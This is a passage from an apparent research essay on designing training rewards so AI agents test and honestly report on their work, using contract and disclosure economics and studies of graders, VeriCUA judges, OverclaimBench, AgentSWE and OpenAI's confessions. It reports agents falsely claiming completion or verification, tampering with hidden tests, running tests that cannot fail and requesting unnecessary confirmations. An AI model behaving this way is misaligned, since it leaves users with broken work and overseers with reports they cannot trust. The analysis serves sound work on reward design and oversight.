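If the reward cannot exceed 1, no contract of this kind can do better than that. When the work has a 95% chance of being sound, the limit falls to 0.05, because guessing "sound" is nearly always right. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds a related limit for an agent that can keep gathering information before guessing which of two states is true. In one of its examples, a higher reward for correctly naming one state keeps the agent gathering information even as that state comes to seem unlikely. But if the agent starts out confident enough that this state is true, no contract can get it to gather any.

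Equal pay for every correct verdict works badly when the test is unreliable. In the shipping example, one test catches half of the faults but also fails 30% of sound work. Work that fails this test is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so the inspector would say "sound" whatever the result and has no reason to run the test. A client can fix this by paying less for the verdict that is easier to guess. If a correct "sound" earns 3/7 (about 0.43) and a correct "faulty" earns 1, guessing either verdict without testing earns 0.3 on average. Running the test and reporting its result earns 0.06 more.

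A client could also ask for the probability that the work is sound and grade the answer with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real belief gives the highest expected score. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that not all scoring rules encourage people to gather information that takes effort or money to get. One common proper rule is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of 1 − (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the work is sound and 0 if not.

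| What the client pays | Value of a perfect test to the inspector | Value of the unreliable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any correct verdict | 0.30 | 0 |
| The quadratic score | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| 3/7 for a correct "sound", 1 for a correct "faulty" | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Economists call the last contract V-shaped because a graph of the expected payment against the inspector's belief falls to a low point at 0.7, the belief of someone who has not looked, and rises on both sides. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that when payments have fixed limits and the agent either makes an effort or doesn't, a V-shaped rule encourages effort best, sometimes by a large margin over the quadratic rule. *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* (Köhler, 2004) similarly shows that paying experts whenever events confirm their recommendation is in general not the best contract. It argues that the practice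 is common because clients don't know what better information costs the expert.

All of these contracts require the client to learn the truth eventually. Suppose the client never notices 90% of the faults and treats that work as sound. An inspector who correctly reports one of these faults then looks wrong and earns nothing. Even the best contract with pay between 0 and 1 makes a perfect test worth only about 0.02, down from 0.3. Better payment design therefore cannot make up for a client or grader who misses a large share of faults.

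Requiring the inspector to prove a fault, for example with an input that crashes the program, can help because it lets the client confirm faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. An inspector who earns only 1 for each proven fault has a reason to spend up to 0.3 on looking, regardless of what the client would have missed. The inspector must not be the one who did the work, because a worker on the same contract could earn 1 every time by adding a fault and then proving it was there.

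### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Sellers who test their own products can withhold bad results. A law meant to prevent this by making them disclose every result may lead them to test less.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines a seller who can test for free and buyers who cannot see whether the seller has tested. The same reasoning applies to the worker from the earlier examples, whose work is sound with probability 0.7 and whose client pays the probability that it is sound, given what the client knows. If workers had no duty to disclose and the client paid 0.7 when they were silent, they would do best to test, show a pass for 1 and keep quiet about a failure for 0.7, which averages 0.91. A client who understood this would pay silent workers nothing, so every worker would have to test to avoid seeming to hide a failure.

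If workers must disclose their test results and always do, a worker who reports no result hasn't tested. Tested and untested work then both earn 0.7 on average, as in the earlier example, so workers won't test if testing takes even slight effort.

When tests cost money, silence is harder to interpret. Suppose half of the workers can test for 0.1 and the others cannot test at all. If workers have no duty to report their results and everyone who can test does so, work submitted without a result is sound with probability 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. A worker who can test then expects 0.76 from testing, after paying for the test, and 0.54 from not testing. With a duty to report, testing yields 0.60 and not testing yields 0.70, so nobody tests.

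*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives a fuller model of firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Without a duty to disclose, firms reveal good news and hide bad news. Buyers are only partly suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have investigated the risk. A duty to disclose makes learning the risk less valuable to the firm, but the information still has some value because it helps the firm set a better price. Consumers are better off when firms disclose what they know, but firms learn more when they can stay silent, so either rule can be better for society.

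Less testing is not always harmful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that makes a thing more valuable from foreknowledge that only helps one side get a better bargain. In his model, people investigate too much when they are free to stay silent, and it is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they learn. But buyers may need the right to stay silent, because otherwise they would not look for socially useful information.

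Polinsky and Shavell also identify two cases in which a duty to disclose does not reduce testing. In the first, firms are strictly liable, meaning they pay for any harm their products cause, however careful they were. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't care what firms disclose, and the duty has no effect. In the second, the government can perfectly control how much firms test. Actual regulations control testing only partly. For example, American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

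These results match the graders discussed earlier quite closely. Penalising an agent for every fault it knows about and hides is a duty to disclose, and it gave the agent in the four-policy example a reason to stop testing. A grader that tests the final state resembles strict liability. The reward depends on whether the work is sound, so finding or admitting a fault doesn't lower it.

Heavier penalties for hiding bad news may not help in markets either. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found that sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding information rise or when buyers are more likely to detect the withholding. A likely reason is that buyers receive the damages, so they will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about. This effect should not appear in training, because no grader raises an agent's reward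 in the hope of compensation.

### Where training differs from a contract

An expert can turn down a contract, so economists look for the lowest payments the expert will accept. An agent in training can't refuse its rewards, and a developer saves no money by setting the reward for a correct "sound" at 3/7 instead of 1. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so only the differences between rewards affect training.

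An expert can also read the terms of the reward before deciding whether to check, whereas an agent learns them mostly through its own attempts. If none of those attempts includes a check, even a large reward for checking has no effect. Models that guess what the grader rewards may respond sooner, but to their guess rather than to the actual terms.

In the disclosure models, buyers grow suspicious of sellers who say nothing, but a judge treats missing tests as a bad sign only if its developers have prompted or trained it to do so. Unlike the owner in Demski and Sappington's model, developers can observe whether the agent ran a test, because the transcript records it. A grader can therefore reward the agent directly for running the test, although it may not be able to tell whether the test was any good.

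An agent makes the work it reports on, so a scoring rule based only on accuracy would give it full marks for deliberately breaking its work and predicting with certainty that it will fail. Rewards for accurate reports therefore have to be added to a larger reward for sound work.

### Changing one quantity at a time

A grader can change three quantities in the formula for the value of a check: the miss rate m, the reward x after an unrepaired discovery, and the cost term c. The table starts from the transcript-reading grader in the earlier example, with m = 0.9 and x = 0.2. The other figures are the same as in that example.

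| Change to the grader | What it moves | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −0.12 |
| Inspects the final state, missing 20% of faults, and ignores the transcript | m falls to 0.2, x stays at 0.2 | +0.09 |
| Gives 0.6 for an admitted fault | x rises to 0.6 | −0.06 |
| Adds 0.2 if the transcript contains a test | c falls from 0.03 to −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Inspects the final state and gives 0.6 for an admitted fault | m falls to 0.2, x rises to 0.6 | +0.15 |

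Raising x alone is a weak remedy. With a miss rate of 0.9, the agent would break even on checking only if an admitted fault earned 1, the same as sound work, and it would then have no reason to do the work.

### Graders that inspect the result

Hidden tests and graders that inspect the final state both lower m and make x equal to m. But writing a test program for every task is slow, and some developers are training models to do the inspection. *VeriCUA* (October 2026) trains a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge reads the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, writes a list of conditions for success, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then searches the live environment the agent left behind for evidence on the unresolved conditions. In one example, the task was to turn off a presentation program's Presenter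 Console, and no recorded screenshot showed the setting. The judge named the menu that contained it, and the probe reached it in two steps. When another judge made a vaguer request, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with a test program 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% when it could use the probe twice. It was less reliable on websites, agreeing 62.8% of the time. Larger models without the training did no better overall. Given the same instructions and examples, GPT-5.4 averaged 68.7% across desktop, mobile and web tasks, while a trained judge with 4 billion parameters averaged 74.1%.

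The researchers then trained an agent using the judge's verdicts as the reward. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, and afterwards it solved 132. With a judge that read only screenshots, the gain was four tasks instead of nine. The advantage is modest, and the experiment did not measure how often the agent checked its own work.

Some failures still earned full reward. During this training, the judge disagreed with the test program on 18.6% of attempts. Wrongly rejected successes and missing verdicts can account for at most 5 percentage points of this, so at least 13% of all attempts must have been failures that the judge passed. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed is higher than that. The judge used the probe on only 4.3% of attempts, so an agent could still earn reward by making its last few screenshots look right.

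A different system from October 2026, also called *VeriCUA*, has a verifier that can run code as well as look at the screen. This verifier produced fewer false positives, the kind of error that raises m, than the verifiers its developers compared it with.

The first system's rewards for its judge, which depend on whether it used the probe, show how hard it is to price the decision to gather evidence. A correct verdict earns 1 without the probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict earns −0.7 without the probe and −0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict earns −1. If the judge is right with probability p₁ without probing and p₂ after probing, its expected rewards are

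1.7p₁ − 0.7 without the probe and p₂ − 0.3 with it.

If the probe would settle the question, using it raises the judge's expected reward whenever p₁ is below about 0.82. But even if the probe reveals nothing, so that p₂ = p₁, using it raises the expected reward when p₁ is below about 0.57. This is because the reward penalizes mistakes less when they follow a probe. For example, a judge that is right half the time averages 0.15 by guessing and 0.20 by using a useless probe and then guessing.

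The trained judge did not obviously exploit its discount for checking. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of the probe's actions looked for relevant evidence when the trained judge directed it, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 did. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% under GPT-5.4 to 5.5% under the trained judge. However, an agent trained with similar discounts could learn to run a meaningless test whenever it was unsure.

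Graders that inspect the result have other loopholes. The Qwen Team and Fu reported that agents can tamper with hidden tests or prepare only for the tests they expect.

### Paying for the test itself

A grader that reads the transcript can give a bonus to any attempt that includes a test, which lowers c. But a test that cannot fail also earns the bonus, as in the four-policy example. A real test may also earn the bonus without covering the finished work if the agent changes the work afterwards.

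*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found cases of this kind. Six of the final reports on newly built agents made claims that the record contradicted. In four of them, the agent wrote that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version of the code, or of the part the claim covered, had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, described its finished program's output in two trial cases, but it had never run the version it submitted. A grader that only checked whether the transcript contained a test could have rewarded this report.

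The economics of certification suggests that agents who choose their own tests will usually choose easy ones. *Test Design*, a paper on sellers who design tests for their own assets, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate this market. It finds that a planner could make the market more efficient by raising the standard for a pass. The rule about bicycle brakes has the opposite weakness, because the regulator chooses the test and manufacturers don't have to check anything else.

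Developers could instead reward tests for the errors they can detect. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they deliberately add small errors to a program and count how many its tests catch. Suppose a grader makes ten broken copies of the agent's work and adds 0.03 to the reward for each one that the agent's tests reject. A real test that rejects six of them would add 0.18, raising the value of the check from −0.12 to +0.06, while a test that cannot fail would add nothing.

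An agent could still earn most of this reward by testing only the parts of its work that it trusts. Its tests would catch the errors planted there without checking the part it doubts. A developer could counter this by planting errors throughout the work, but couldn't plant one in a feature that the agent left out.

### Paying for admissions on impossible tasks

OpenAI changed x in training after finding that its o3 model sometimes made false claims about its actions and said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because doing so successfully earns a high reward. This supports the first premise of the checking argument, that some training graders reward apparent completion. But OpenAI presents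 this as a possibility and also mentions deceptive text in pretraining data. The card does not report an experiment that isolates the cause in o3.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking, the successor to o3, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or needed network access or hardware the agent did not have. Others required tools that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. Still others left out something essential, such as the image a question was about.

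| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

GPT-5 Thinking did better with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. In ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In a separate check, the monitor found 84% of deceptive conversations, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive.

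The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison cannot show how much the new reward contributed. The three tests in the table also closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, where the share correctly declined rose from 44% to 53%.

OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete in OverclaimBench. Tosato found that the models explicitly claimed to have finished in 48.4% of these incomplete reviews, so in most of the rest they hid the gap by not mentioning it. OverclaimBench did not test o3, which might have done even worse.

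An agent may be rewarded differently on impossible tasks than on long reviews it could finish. When an image is missing or a tool returns an error, the obstacle is obvious and the agent cannot do the work. The new reward raises x in those cases. In a long review, no error message shows that the agent skipped something. If graders still accept a confident summary on long, feasible tasks, m stays high there and an admission still earns less than a false claim. Tosato draws a similar lesson from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which standard safety training removed misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents.

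Rewarding agents for admitting failure also gives them a reason to give up too soon. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and the agent cannot tell at first which ones. It earns 1 for solving a feasible task or admitting failure on an impossible one, and nothing otherwise. If it can solve 60% of the feasible tasks, trying every task earns an average of 0.54, while giving up at once earns 0.1. On a harder set, where it can solve only 5% of the feasible tasks, trying earns 0.045 and giving up still earns 0.1. Training would then favour false reports of failure on the tasks where the agent most needs practice.

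The same reward can encourage a useful kind of checking. An agent that finds out whether the task is possible before deciding whether to continue earns 0.64 on the easier set and 0.145 on the harder one. Both are more than it can earn with either fixed policy, as long as finding out doesn't reduce its reward too much. This reward has the same structure as the inspector's contract, with "impossible" in place of "faulty". It works because the developers made the obstacles and know which tasks have them. On other tasks, they face the same difficulty as with rewards based on exact probabilities, which require a simulator that contains the answer.

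False reports of failure do not seem common so far. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted claims in nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, and false reports of failure could become more common if developers rewarded admissions much more.

Models may also find subtler ways to avoid doing the work. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists two deceptive behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" and "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Judging by their names, both may be ways to appear careful or diligent without gathering useful evidence. Rewarding models for stopping to ask could encourage the first, and rewarding them for using tools could encourage the second, though it is not known whether either did.

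### A separately scored confession

Most graders base the reward on the same output in which the agent reports faults to the user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the reporting from the reward. After answering, the model receives a request for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting to a shortcut in the confession.

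In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model doubted that it could count exactly, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it said that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. A model could also reach zero by always confessing, so the figure should be read alongside the rate of false confessions. OpenAI reports that errors in confessions were typically benign and came from honest confusion.

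In another experiment, OpenAI tested the effect of a poor grader by having a weaker model score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that convinces the grader. The experiments were small, and a model that is better at lying might find inventing a story easier.

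Adding a confession does not directly change m, x or c for the main answer. If the grader reads the transcript, a failed test still lowers the main reward, and the check in the running example is still worth −0.12. If the grader reads only the report, the result depends on whether the agent would have been honest. An agent that used to admit its faults in the report could now admit them only in the confession. The value of a check would then rise from −0.12 to −0.015, because admitting faults would no longer lower the agent's reward. The developers would learn about the faults, but a user who saw only the report would not.

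Confessions also do little to directly encourage a model to look for faults. A model that has tested its work can report on it more accurately, but OpenAI applies the confession's reward only to the confession, so the reward does not directly reinforce the earlier decision to run the test. Almost all missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. An agent that never tests its work will make many mistakes without realising it, and it can leave them all out of an honest confession.

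Developers could spread the confession's reward over the whole attempt. Suppose an agent earns w for correctly saying whether its final work is sound. With the running figures, an agent that has not checked its work is right half the time. One that has checked is right 80% of the time, because it knows about the faults it found and has repaired half of them. Checking therefore adds 0.3w to the reward on average, so w must exceed 0.4 to outweigh the loss of 0.12 under the grader that reads the transcript.

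Applying the confession reward to the work as well would remove the separation that made confessing safe, because the model could then raise its confession score by changing the work. It might choose a simpler approach that is easy to describe, or fail in an obvious way and say so. The grader would also need a way to determine whether the work was sound, and with that it could reward sound work directly. A grader that can only compare the confession with the transcript would rate "I did not test this" as complete and accurate, so the agent could write that every time and never run a test.
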